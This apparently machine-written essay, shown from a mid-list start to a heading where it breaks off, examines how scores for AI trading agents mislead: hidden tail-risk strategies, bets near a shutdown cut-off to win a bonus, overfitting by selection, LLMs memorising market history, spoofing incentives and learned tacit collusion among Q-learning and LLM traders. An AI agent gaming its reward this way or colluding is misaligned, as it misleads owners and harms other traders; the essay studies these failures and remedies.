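- **High-water mark.** The manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This doesn't affect the mimic, whose fund sets a new peak every year until it crashes.
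- **Postponed bonus.** If the mimic's fund survives ten years, he receives $43.3 million. The working paper calls this the expected bonus, but that appears to leave out the 61% chance of a crash. Including it gives $16.7 million, which is still plenty for someone with no skill.
- **A stake in the fund.** The options are fairly priced, so on average the mimic's own money neither grows nor shrinks, and he still collects fees from everyone else.
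- **A forfeitable deposit.** Suppose that the manager puts up $10 million and loses it if the fund crashes. The mimic will stay away unless the total fee is above $15.9 million. But a skilled manager could turn the same $10 million into $25.9 million by investing it privately, so she will also want at least $15.9 million.

A deposit large enough to deter every mimic would therefore deter every skilled manager. This argument assumes that the mimic cares only about the average outcome, but Foster and Young point out that a cautious mimic could spread the risk over several funds. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no payment scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delayed bonuses and clawback (taking back bonuses already paid) don't solve the problem unless investors can also see the managers'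 positions and strategies.

The argument about deposits doesn't apply to an agent in training, which has no savings to invest elsewhere and can't turn the job down. Its designer can therefore make the penalty for a crash as large as necessary, but the penalty doesn't affect what the agent learns until a crash appears in the training data. The owner of a live agent can also inspect all its orders, while hedge-fund investors often can't see the fund's trades.

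### What cut-offs and rankings encourage

A common safeguard is to shut an agent down when its drawdown reaches a limit, such as 10%. The 1% strategy does not reach that limit until the month in which it loses 99% of the account.

If the agent is trying to survive or win a prize, the limit may also affect what kind of risk it takes. Suppose that an agent's account has fallen from $100 to $92, that its owner will shut it down at $90, and that it earns a bonus if it gets back to $100. With small, fair bets, it has a 20% chance of reaching $100 before $90. A single fair bet that either gains $8 or loses $30 has a 79% chance of winning. The agent is shut down whether it falls to $90 or $62, so if it cares only about the bonus, it will prefer the single bet despite the larger possible loss. It can't do this if its trades always allow an exit at $90, but prices can jump overnight, and a sold option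 can lose several times its premium at once.

Whether an agent raises its risk near a cut-off depends on how much it stands to lose. In *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, Yang and colleagues model a manager who expects years of future fees and so cuts leverage after losses to keep the fund from closing. An agent that maximises rewards over many months could learn the same caution, but one whose reward ends with the contest or training episode has much less reason to.

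Rank-based prizes can fail even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose nine agents use the 1% strategy and a tenth reliably earns 0.8% a month through skill. The tenth wins a year-long contest only if all nine others crash, which has a probability of about three in a billion. On average, one of the nine will crash and the other eight will finish ahead of the skilled agent, which is the only one worth keeping.

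### Whether agents have found these pay-offs

Some trading networks, such as Vanta (formerly the Proprietary Trading Network), already pay participants according to scores. The company Taoshi runs Vanta on Bittensor, a blockchain platform that rewards useful computing work with tokens. Participants, who may be people or programs, send in trades, and other computers simulate the resulting portfolios. TAO Daily's *Taoshi (SN8)* lists the Sharpe ratio, the maximum drawdown and the Omega ratio (total gains divided by total losses) among the measures in the score. A copy of the project's documentation, *Proprietary Trading Network*, describes a rule that eliminates any participant with a drawdown above 10%.

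Combining several measures protects less than it seems to, because a record without a crash improves all of them. The 1% strategy has an Omega ratio of about 13 in a quiet year, though its ratio over all outcomes is 1. The network also requires collateral and destroys some of it when a participant breaks the rules or performs too poorly. According to TAO Daily's *How Vanta (Subnet 8) Is Building the Infrastructure*, it has destroyed more than 15,000 tokens this way, but it's unclear from that figure whether any participants were hiding risk. Copy-trading platforms, where customers automatically copy the trades of people on a leaderboard, create a similar incentive and may not require collateral.

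No published case appears to show a learning agent, or a participant in one of these networks, discovering how to raise its score by hiding rare losses. The argument that they will rests on theory and on the behavior of human fund managers. Goetzmann and colleagues cite press reports about Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. The fund promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell more than 30%, and apparently earned part of its return by selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

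Foster and Young also mention research showing that the returns of many hedge funds that invest in shares resemble those of put sellers. They point out that this doesn't prove the managers intended it. A manager who sincerely believes in a strategy can have exactly the same record as a fraud.

A learning algorithm can also hide rare losses unintentionally. If it trained on five years of the 1% strategy's returns, the data would have a 55% chance of containing no crash. The algorithm would then correctly find no serious losses in its data.

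### Charging for the loss in advance

One remedy is to deduct the expected loss from a crash from every month's score. For the 1% strategy, that is a 1% probability times a 99% loss, or 0.99% a month. The monthly gain falls to 0.01%, and the annual Sharpe ratio in a year without a crash falls from 3.5 to 0.03. When a crash happens, the program should count only the part of the loss it hasn't already deducted.

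However, someone has to estimate the probability of a crash. If the owner thinks a crash is half as likely as it really is, the Sharpe ratio is still 1.7. Past data are little help, because Lo calculates that it would take 475 years of records to estimate a 5% annual probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Where options exist, their prices are a better guide. The program can charge the agent what it would cost to insure against the loss, which removes the profit from selling the same insurance at a fair price.

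The choice of scenario matters just as much. If Integral's description of its strategy was accurate, a stress test with a 30% fall in the underlying stocks would have shown no loss. An agent trained against one fixed scenario could learn to take positions that lose money only in slightly worse ones. Value at risk, a standard measure of the loss a portfolio will exceed only, say, 5% of the time, has the same weakness. For the 1% strategy, the monthly value at risk at that level is a loss of about 0.7%, because the crash falls within the 5% of outcomes that the measure leaves out.

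### Delayed reward and clawback

Delaying an agent's reward gives a crash more time to occur, but the delay must be very long. The 1% strategy has a 70% chance of getting through three years without a crash, a 55% chance for five years and a 30% chance for ten. The right delay depends on how often crashes happen, not on how long each trade lasts. All of Capital Decimation's puts expired within three months, but waiting three months to score each one would have revealed almost none of the risk.

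Some evidence from human managers suggests that longer evaluation periods help. *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance* (Ma, Tang and Gómez, 2016) found that mutual funds did better afterwards when their managers' pay depended explicitly on performance, especially performance measured over a longer period. This is a correlation, and better-run firms may be more likely to choose such contracts. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) found in a theoretical model that judging a manager by a short-term Sharpe ratio significantly harms investors, even when their horizon is only slightly longer than the manager's.

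*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) proposes contracts that also vary the delay, moving a manager's payment dates according to cumulative performance. In the paper's model, managers are most tempted to hide tail risk when they are impatient, or when their skill is scalable and earns a high profit per unit of risk. Even a skilled trader may therefore hide tail risk to attract money faster than honest results would.

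An agent has no bonus to claw back. In training, the designer can instead keep the reward for a decision provisional and deduct any later loss from the reward for the trades that created the risk, even if the agent made them months earlier. Otherwise the penalty may fall on whatever the agent was doing on the day of the crash. An owner who allocates capital by score can release extra money in stages, but after a crash can take back only what is left.

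The owner can also test a copy of the agent in a simulated crash. The test may reveal behavior that years of good returns would not, such as responding to a 9% fall by multiplying a holding more than fivefold, as Lo's second fund did.

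## Overfitting by selection and by memory

An agent that hides no risk can still have an excellent score and no skill if its owner tested many agents and kept the best one. Backtests make this easy because a program can quickly run a hundred versions of an agent through years of past prices. LLM agents add a second problem, because the model's training data may cover those years and the model may have memorized which stocks went up.

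### The best of many worthless strategies

A strategy without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but over one year its measured ratio typically lands about 1 above or below that. The best of several such strategies will usually look good. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how good. With N independent strategies and y years of data, the expected best annual Sharpe ratio is about

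[0.423 × F⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × F⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))] / √y

where e is 2.718 and F⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of outcomes below it. For 100 strategies and one year, F⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and F⁻¹(0.9963) is 2.68, so the expected best is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5.

| Strategies tried | 3 months of data | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
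| 100 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

From then on, each of these winners would earn nothing on average. The three-month column applies to a backtest as short as Trading-R1's.

The formula also gives a minimum backtest length, the years of data needed for the expected best Sharpe ratio to fall to a chosen level. For a ratio of 1, that is 2.5 years for 10 strategies, 5 years for 45 and 6.4 years for 100. With five years of data, the assumptions Bailey and colleagues make imply a 44% chance of finding a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1 after trying 45, and the chance reaches 95% after about 235. Their claim that anyone who tries more than 45 is almost guaranteed to find one is therefore a little strong.

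But 235 is not many. One popular rule is to hold a stock whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over the last n days, where n is larger. Testing every pair of whole numbers up to 50 takes 1,225 backtests, although many of them make nearly the same trades, so they amount to far fewer independent tries.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this into a test of the winning strategy. It has four steps:

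1. Count the independent strategies tried, N, including every one that was thrown away.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
3. Multiply it by the part of the formula in square brackets. The result, SR₀, is the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce.
4. Compare the winner's ratio, SR, with SR₀:

DSR = F{ (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √[1 − γ₃SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1)SR²] }

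Here n is the number of returns, γ₃ and γ₄ are their skewness and kurtosis, and F(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The minimum track record length uses the same comparison, but here the ratio to beat rises with the number of tries.

Suppose an owner tests several versions of an agent on one year of daily prices. The versions' annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 1. The best version has a ratio of 3.0, and its returns follow a bell curve.

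| Versions tried | Best ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | over 99% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 40% |

The winner's record is the same in every row, so someone who sees only that record can't tell which row applies. Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried.

The calculation is also easy to get wrong. Its inputs must be ratios per period, and according to the documentation for fynance, a software library that includes the test, annual figures push the result towards 1. In the third row, using annual figures would turn 68% into 99.9%.

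### The probability of backtest overfitting

A more familiar safeguard is to hold back some data and test the winner on it. This works once. If 20 versions fail on the held-back year and the next one passes, the held-back year has become part of the search. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, describe hold-out tests as unreliable for backtests and propose a method that tests the selection process itself:

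1. Record every version's returns over the same period, and cut the period into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Use half of the blocks as practice data and the other half as test data.
3. Find the version with the best score on the practice data and see how it ranks on the test data.
4. Repeat this for every possible way of dividing the blocks in half.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of divisions in which the version that wins in practice ranks in the bottom half in the test. Sixteen blocks can be divided into practice and test halves in 12,870 ways. A small example uses three versions, four quarters, and total return as the score.

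| Version | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7% | +2% | −2% | 0% | +7% |
| B | −1% | +2% | +5% | −3% | +3% |
| C | +1% | +1% | +1% | 0% | +3% |

An owner looking at the whole year would pick A. There are six ways to split the quarters:

| Practice quarters | Winner | Winner's rank in the other two quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 3rd |
| 1 and 3 | A | 1st |
| 1 and 4 | A | 3rd |
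| 2 and 3 | B | 3rd |
| 2 and 4 | A | 1st |
| 3 and 4 | B | 3rd |

The winner came last in four of the six, so the PBO is 67%. If the versions differed only by luck, the PBO would be around 50%, because a good practice score would not help predict the test score.

PBO compares the versions only with one another, so a low PBO doesn't mean that the winner makes money. It also can't detect an advantage that is present in every block. A version that does well because its language model has memorized the whole period will win on both the practice blocks and the test blocks.

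### How well backtests predicted later results

Quantopian was a website where people wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtest of each of 888 of these algorithms with its simulated results on at least six months of later data, which its author could not have used. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (a correlation below 0.16).

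Part of that weakness is ordinary noise. If the algorithms' true annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, a five-year backtest would explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month Sharpe ratios, even without any overfitting. But noise doesn't explain their finding that the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms that had been backtested more times. They could check this because Quantopian knew how many backtests each author had run.

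Volatility and maximum drawdown in the backtest were better guides than the Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model that combined many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation on algorithms it had not seen, so the backtests contained some information.

Professionals have the same problem. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The strategies' performance deteriorated by a median of 73% between the backtest and live use.

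### Counting the trials of an agent that keeps changing

An agent steered by a performance score does this kind of selection continuously. Each rewritten prompt, revised reward or new allocation is another trial, and few builders count these trials.

The number of trials to count depends on the claim. Suppose a program rewrites an agent's instructions every week for a year, as ATLAS would. A claim that the whole arrangement makes money counts as one trial if its design was fixed beforehand and the owner reports all 52 weeks, because each version traded on prices that did not exist when the program wrote it. But if the owner claims that version 37 is especially good because it had the best week, that is the best of 52 trials. For a stock with an annual volatility of 40%, the best of 52 worthless versions would gain nearly 13% in one week, which scores about 82 out of 100 on the ATLAS scale.

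The same goes for allocation. The return on the whole pot is one record, but anyone who claims that the current leader has skill has to count every agent that competed for the money, including those the owner dropped. When designers revise a reward, each retraining counts if they looked at the result before choosing what to keep, and so does each random seed.

A usable count takes three steps:

1. **Keep a ledger.** For every version, record the exact prompt, reward or allocation, the data used to score it, and its full series of returns. Include the failures and any versions that someone edited by hand.
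2. **Group versions that trade alike.** Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the movement in the returns. *Deflated Sharpe ratio*, an encyclopedia article, describes clustering the trials instead.
3. **Use the number of groups as N.** If 52 rewrites fall into ten groups, the best annual ratio to expect from luck over a year is 1.6, compared with 2.3 for 52 independent versions.

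Grouping related trials can make a large difference. Of the 775 overnight programs that Mistral-7B wrote, about 440 ran. If those had been independent and worthless, the best would still be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 3.0 on a year of data by chance. Nearly all of them used the same library, so the number of independent trials was probably much smaller.

Even a few trials can inflate the best score when the test is short. The news-reading prompt that Yang chose from six scored 0.104 in its tuning month of 20 trading days. With six unrelated prompts that had no predictive power, the best would be expected to score about 0.28 by luck. Yang's six were variations on one prompt, so the score expected from luck is lower than that.

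Counting the versions tried understates the risk of overfitting when an optimiser uses the scores to keep building on the best version, testing on the same past data each time. Suppose each rewording shifts the backtest's Sharpe ratio at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. An optimiser that tries ten rewordings each round and keeps the best adds about 0.47 per round. If the gains didn't diminish, they would total 4.7 after ten rounds, while the best of 100 unrelated strategies would reach only 2.5. The gains would diminish in practice, but a guided search can still overfit faster than a random one.

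To group versions by their returns, the owner also needs to run all of them on the same prices. For an LLM agent, those are usually past prices, which the model may have memorized.

### What a language model remembers

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the simulated date. With an ordinary program, this happens when someone feeds it data from after that date, such as a company's revised accounts instead of the ones first published. With a language model, it can happen even if every input was available at the time, because the model's training data includes later reports of the same events.

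*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 remember about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. The models were asked 2,000 questions, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on 15 March 2022. A price within 1% of the right answer earned a full point, and one within 3% earned half a point. The models averaged 85% on prices, 90% on trends and 93% on how stocks had reacted to particular events.

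Splitting the data by date doesn't help if the model's training data already covers the test period. Xia and colleagues found that 50 of the 80 core systems they examined reported a time-consistent split, but such a split usually applies only to the data the builders used, not to the base model's training data. Trading-R1, for example, held out the mid-2024 months it was tested on, but its base model came out in April 2025 and could have been trained on text about them. Trade-R1 started from a model in the same family, but its test period came after that model's release.

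### Before and after the training cut-off

The most direct test compares an agent's results before and after its model's training cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) on Nasdaq-100 stocks, all using GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. They chose two six-month periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.8% in the middle of 2021 and 13.4% in the second half of 2024.

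After the cut-off, the Sharpe ratios of all five fell by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCON), and their total returns fell by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem).

Leakage would produce a fall like this, but chance or ordinary overfitting could too. A Sharpe ratio estimated from six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents share one model, one market and the same two periods, so their results aren't independent. Overfitting would have inflated the earlier results if the designers had tuned the agents on prices from around that time. The paper's statement that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" goes beyond its data, since TradingAgents made 59% on Nvidia in the later comparison, from July 2024 to June 2025, against 28% for buying and holding.

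In a second experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the agents' inputs at 30 important dates for each of ten well-known stocks. They removed earnings reports, replaced prices with random ones and changed technical indicators, then checked whether the predictions changed. 69% of TradingAgents' predictions and 82% of FinMem's stayed the same.

An agent that ignores its inputs may be relying on memory or just on habit. If an agent always answered "buy", 100% of its predictions would stay unchanged even though it remembered nothing. The two experiments also give different results on which agents depend most on memory. QuantAgent had the smallest fall in Sharpe ratio but the second-highest share of unchanged predictions.

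Training an agent on market history can add to the problem. Li, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on news and prices for 30 large US stocks from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which was part of the training data. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. Accuracy fell by about a fifth on data outside the training set.

Their own system, FactFin, has the language model write trading code instead of making each decision. It kept only 24% to 34% of its decisions when the inputs changed. However, FactFin selects its code partly by this measure, so the low figures show that the selection worked, but not necessarily that the system has stopped relying on memory.

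### Twenty years of prices

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines overfitting by selection. Published tests of LLM agents often cover only a few months and a few famous stocks, such as Tesla and Amazon, that the researchers already know did well. This survivorship bias inflates returns even if the agent has no access to future data.

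The FINSABER framework tests strategies on US stocks from 2004 to 2024. For each test window, it selects stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the start of that window, including those that later failed or left the exchange. The tests included FinMem and FinAgent alongside simple rules, statistical forecasts and reinforcement learning.

They began by repeating an earlier test in which FinMem traded Tesla stock over the period from October 2022 to April 2023. The published return was 62%. Their rerun returned 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both still beat holding the stock, which fell 20%.

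The advantage disappeared in the longer test. With five stocks chosen at random in each window, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. With stocks that had recently risen, the ratios were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. FinAgent had the highest average annual return in that group, at 14%, but with high risk. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha in either of the two sets of stocks for which the paper reports alpha.

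FINSABER controls which stocks the agents trade and what data they receive, but it does not remove the model's memory. Li, Kim and colleagues point out that any leakage from that memory should help the LLM agents, so the conclusion that the agents underperform still stands.

The models' training data probably covered most of these 20 years, yet their agents still did worse than buying and holding, which makes it harder to attribute all the profits in earlier backtests to memory. Perhaps models remember famous stocks and dramatic events much better than the daily prices of ordinary companies. The questions in *Profit Mirage* were mostly about famous stocks and events.

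### Hiding names and dates

Hiding a stock's name and the date should stop a model from using them to recall what happened to the stock. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-FIN, a benchmark that can hide stock codes, dates or both. It uses 300 large Chinese stocks and gives the agents only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. A program replaces each code with an alias and each date with a day number, including in the results of any tool the agent uses.

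Masking the stock codes changed the agents' reasoning. In one check, a model that could see the real codes recommended buying more of SH601857 (PetroChina), calling it a "defensive blue-chip". The model could not have learned what the company did from the prices it had received. Given the same numbers with the codes hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 cases.

But masking hardly changed the returns. Zhu and colleagues tested one model, Step-3.5-Flash, on short windows of about 43 trading days, with five random seeds. The table gives the median return.

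| Information available | Names and dates visible | Names and dates hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stock codes only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A table of price data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Tools for looking up price data | −2.11% | −1.83% |

Memory changed which stocks this model bought and the reasons it gave, but made it no money. That result fits FINSABER better than *Profit Mirage*, but it comes from one model trading Chinese shares without news. GPT-4o may have memorized more about Nvidia than Step-3.5-Flash has about PetroChina.

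Zhu and colleagues then tested ten leading models with names and dates hidden, from January 2024 to April 2026. Movements in the market and in common investment styles explained most of the returns. Stock-picking added about zero to one model's returns and lost money for the other nine. These models didn't repeat the long test with the names visible, so the results don't show how much each would have gained from memory.

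### What masking leaves behind

Zhu and colleagues also tested their masking by giving ten language models the masked data for 200 stock-date pairs and asking them to identify both the stock and the date. The best model included the right stock in its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases. Five random guesses among 300 stocks would succeed only 1.7% of the time, so the best model apparently recognised some of the stocks, although Zhu and colleagues describe the results as close to random guessing.

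News is much harder to disguise than prices. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) replaces the names of S&P 500 companies, their subsidiaries and their products, because "the maker of the iPhone" still identifies Apple. Events can identify a company too. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) mentions a company whose shares rose about 318% the day after news of a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. This was Eastman Kodak in July 2020, and a model that has memorized the episode can identify the company without its name. Prices can also reveal a date, since a 12% fall in US shares in one day points to March 2020.

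Removing such details would also remove information that an honest analyst could use. An agent may therefore do worse on masked news because it can no longer recall the outcome or because it lacks the facts it needs to judge the loan.

The same paper proposes a measure of how much a model's forecast relies on memory. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, the measure is clearly positive for forecasts up to that date and drops almost to zero in 2024. Researchers can use it to check a particular model and prompt, including a masked prompt, before they trust a backtest.

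### Models that stop at a date

Another remedy is to train a language model only on text written before the simulated date. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each yearly cut-off, each on about 100 billion tokens. To check that no later text got into the training data, the paper measures how well each model predicts new text. The predictions of a model with a 2020 cut-off get steadily worse for text written after 2020.

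The paper also compares three families of dated models in a trading test. Each model rated the sentiment of company news, and a simulated portfolio bought stocks with good ratings and bet against those with bad ones. The table compares versions trained only on earlier text with versions also trained on later text.

| Model | Sharpe ratio without later text | Sharpe ratio with later text |
|---|---|---|
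| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 |

The third family, ChronoGPT, performed poorly and showed no such pattern. Later text raised the Sharpe ratio by 4% for PIT-4B and 14% for DatedGPT, far less than the falls in *Profit Mirage* would suggest. But the tasks are very different, and rating a news story gives a model less opportunity to use its memory than deciding whether to hold Tesla does. These models are also small, so they probably remember less than GPT-4o.

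Dated models are also small, which is their main drawback. Retraining a leading model for every year of a backtest would be extremely expensive, so a dated model can't show how an agent built on GPT-4o or Claude would have traded in 2015. Text with the wrong date can also get into the training data, for example when someone edits an old web page.

Testing only on the period after the cut-off avoids leakage without retraining, but it leaves a short record. Switching to a newer model moves the cut-off forward and loses most of the clean period. *The Alpha Illusion* (Ye and colleagues, 2026), quoted at length in harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, concludes that public evidence can't yet separate predictive ability from leakage, omitted costs and short-sample noise. It also warns that a model's prior beliefs can act as undisclosed bets. A model that learned to associate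 Nvidia with success will probably still favour it after the cut-off. That preference is no longer leakage then, but it may no longer be profitable either.

Selection and memory can also reinforce each other. If a program rewrites an agent's prompt to raise its score on past data, it will tend to keep any wording that helps the model recall what happened, such as an instruction to consider the historical context of each date. Neither the deflated Sharpe ratio nor the PBO would catch this, and none of these experiments tested for it. A dated model would prevent the recall, but the people writing its instructions would still know how those years turned out and could try many versions.

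## Profit from moving the market or from muted competition

An agent's profit can pass every test in the previous section and still come from deceiving other traders, or from competing with them less. A correction for luck won't flag a trick that moves prices, because the trick keeps working on new data for as long as other traders fall for it. In most of the problems so far, a score misled the agent's owner, but here the owner makes real money at other people's expense.

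A pure profit reward leaves out other traders' losses, and it scores a good forecast and a fake order the same if they earn the same amount. Fines reduce profit, but often years after the trades. With daily rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, a fine imposed two years later counts for 0.6% of its size. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) cites a record settlement of $920 million for spoofing (placing fake orders), which would count for less than $6 million in the agent's total discounted reward. An agent trained in a simulator without a regulator is never fined.

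### Why traders gain by holding back

In 1985, the economist Albert Kyle published a model of trading on private information that researchers still use. In the model, informed traders know what an asset will be worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only everyone's combined orders and uses that total to set the price. The more the informed traders buy, the closer the price gets to the asset's true value and the less they earn on each unit. Two informed traders would therefore both earn more if both bought less.

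| | Trader A's profit | Trader B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 100 | 100 |
| Both hold back | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| A breaks ranks, B holds back | 126.6 | 84.4 |

These figures follow from the version of the model in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), with the competitive profit set to 100. When both traders hold back, each trades 25% less than under competition, which is the amount that a cartel would set. A's most profitable way to cheat is to trade 50% more than this reduced amount, which raises A's profit by 14.1 and lowers B's by 28.1.

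Suppose B responds by competing fully for the next two periods. A then earns 12.5 less in each period than if both had kept holding back, and ends up worse off for having cheated. If B doesn't respond, A should cheat every time. So a cartel lasts among self-interested traders only if they punish cheating.

### How Q-learning traders come to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper, replaced the informed traders with two programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimated values, with one entry for every order size in every situation it can recognise. A situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. That makes 3,100 situations, and with 15 order sizes the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program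 updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The parameter α, set to 0.01, controls how fast old results lose weight, and ρ, set to 0.95, is the discount factor. The program usually chooses the order size with the highest estimate, but early in training it often tries one at random. The two programs can't communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

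They learned to hold back anyway. Dou and colleagues report two mechanisms, which appear in different markets.

**A threat of punishment** develops when there is little noise trading and many investors trade without regard to news about the asset. The last price then reveals how aggressively the other program traded. Both programs hold back while price moves are moderate, but after an unusually large move both trade aggressively and lose money as a result. In one such market, the programs' profits rose about 75% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, which was about 10% more than they would have earned under competition.

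Dou and colleagues tested this by adding extra orders. On average, the programs did not react to a small price shock, but they reacted about equally to medium, large and very large ones, as one would expect if the reaction is triggered once a shock passes a threshold. The researchers also removed the last price from the programs' inputs, and the extra profit fell to zero. This is good evidence that the programs were responding to each other through the price, at least in that market.

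**A learning bias** takes over when noise trading is heavy, or when few investors ignore the news. Suppose a cautious order always earns 100, while an aggressive one earns 310 half the time and loses 90 the other half, for an average of 110. A program that tries the aggressive order once and loses 90 will rate it below the cautious one and stop using it, so it never corrects the estimate. A program that earns 310 will overrate the order, but it will use it again and gradually correct the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Large orders are the most exposed to luck, so the programs stop placing them, and collectively they profit from this mistake.

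The cause is much the same as with a short feedback window. With α at 0.01, an estimate is only about as precise as an average of the last 200 results, however long the program trains, and 200 results are too few in a noisy market.

Under both mechanisms, the programs' profit comes from other traders' losses. In the quiet market, the investors who ignore news lost about as much as the two programs gained. In a noisy one, those investors' losses accounted for about four-fifths of the programs' profit, and noise traders' losses accounted for the rest. The more the programs held back, the less informative prices became and the harder it was to trade without moving them.

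Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues' paper rules out agreement, communication and intent. For the quiet market, this is mostly a dispute about words, since the programs behave as a cartel would. Brown's point is stronger for the noisy market, where neither program does anything to discourage the other from competing. Dou and colleagues concede that some earlier researchers would not call this behavior collusion.

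### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu test whether agents enforce restraint by punishing a rival that breaks it. They copy a running market, including its agents and future random numbers. In the copy, they force one agent to trade for its own immediate gain for one period, then compare how its rival behaves in the two versions. Language models that they had told to punish cheating responded, so the test can detect punishment.

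The outcome index in the table is 0 if the agents trade as aggressively as they would under competition and 1 if they limit their trading as much as a cartel would.

| Agents | Outcome index | Rival's reaction | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.86 | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained by reinforcement learning | 1.18 | None | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 0.01 to 0.04 | None detectable | Unclear |

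The Q-learning traders looked much like a cartel, although they had closed only 0.46 of the gap in profit. But when one cheated, its rival never reacted, and the cheater gained 23% of one period's competitive profit. A version of the program that considered only the current period held back even more, with an index of 1.24, even though later punishment could not affect its choices. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu had the program also update its estimates for orders it hadn't placed, using what those orders would have earned.

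This mostly agrees with Dou and colleagues, who had also forced agents to deviate and found that rivals did not react in noisy markets. Tran and Yu's market also lacks investors who ignore news, and without them Dou and colleagues predict only the learning bias. In a run with a tenth of the noise, rivals did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. The evidence that trading algorithms punish cheating therefore comes mainly from one team's simulations of one kind of market. The evidence is stronger for algorithms that set shop prices. In a pricing game, Tran and Yu's Q-learning agents answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and cheating lost money.

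The language models reached their results differently. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, trained with GRPO against copies of itself, and some of these runs settled on ordering exactly the number that the prompt gave as the asset's value. It did the same when it was the only informed trader. For two traders who follow this rule, the outcome index is

4 × (1 − 1.41/s)

where s is the amount of noise trading relative to how much the asset's value varies. That comes to −1.7 when s is 1, 1.2 when s is 2 and 2.6 when s is 4. Anyone who measured only the outcome would report fierce competition in the first market and something beyond a cartel in the last, from two agents that ignore each other in both. A real cartel would score 1 in all three.

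GPT-5.5 adjusted its orders to the market and traded at almost exactly the competitive level. No language model punished a rival in trading unless someone had told it to.

Prices and profits can mislead even when an agent responds to its rivals. In the pricing game, Tran and Yu trained some copies of the small model against a rival that matched its last price and others against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each copy played against itself, both groups charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the copies trained against the matching rival ignored a price cut, while those trained against the undercutting rival learned to match cuts. In four of nine runs, this matching made a 10% cut unprofitable.

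The models' own words were not much help either. Several pricing models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

### Why the diagnosis matters

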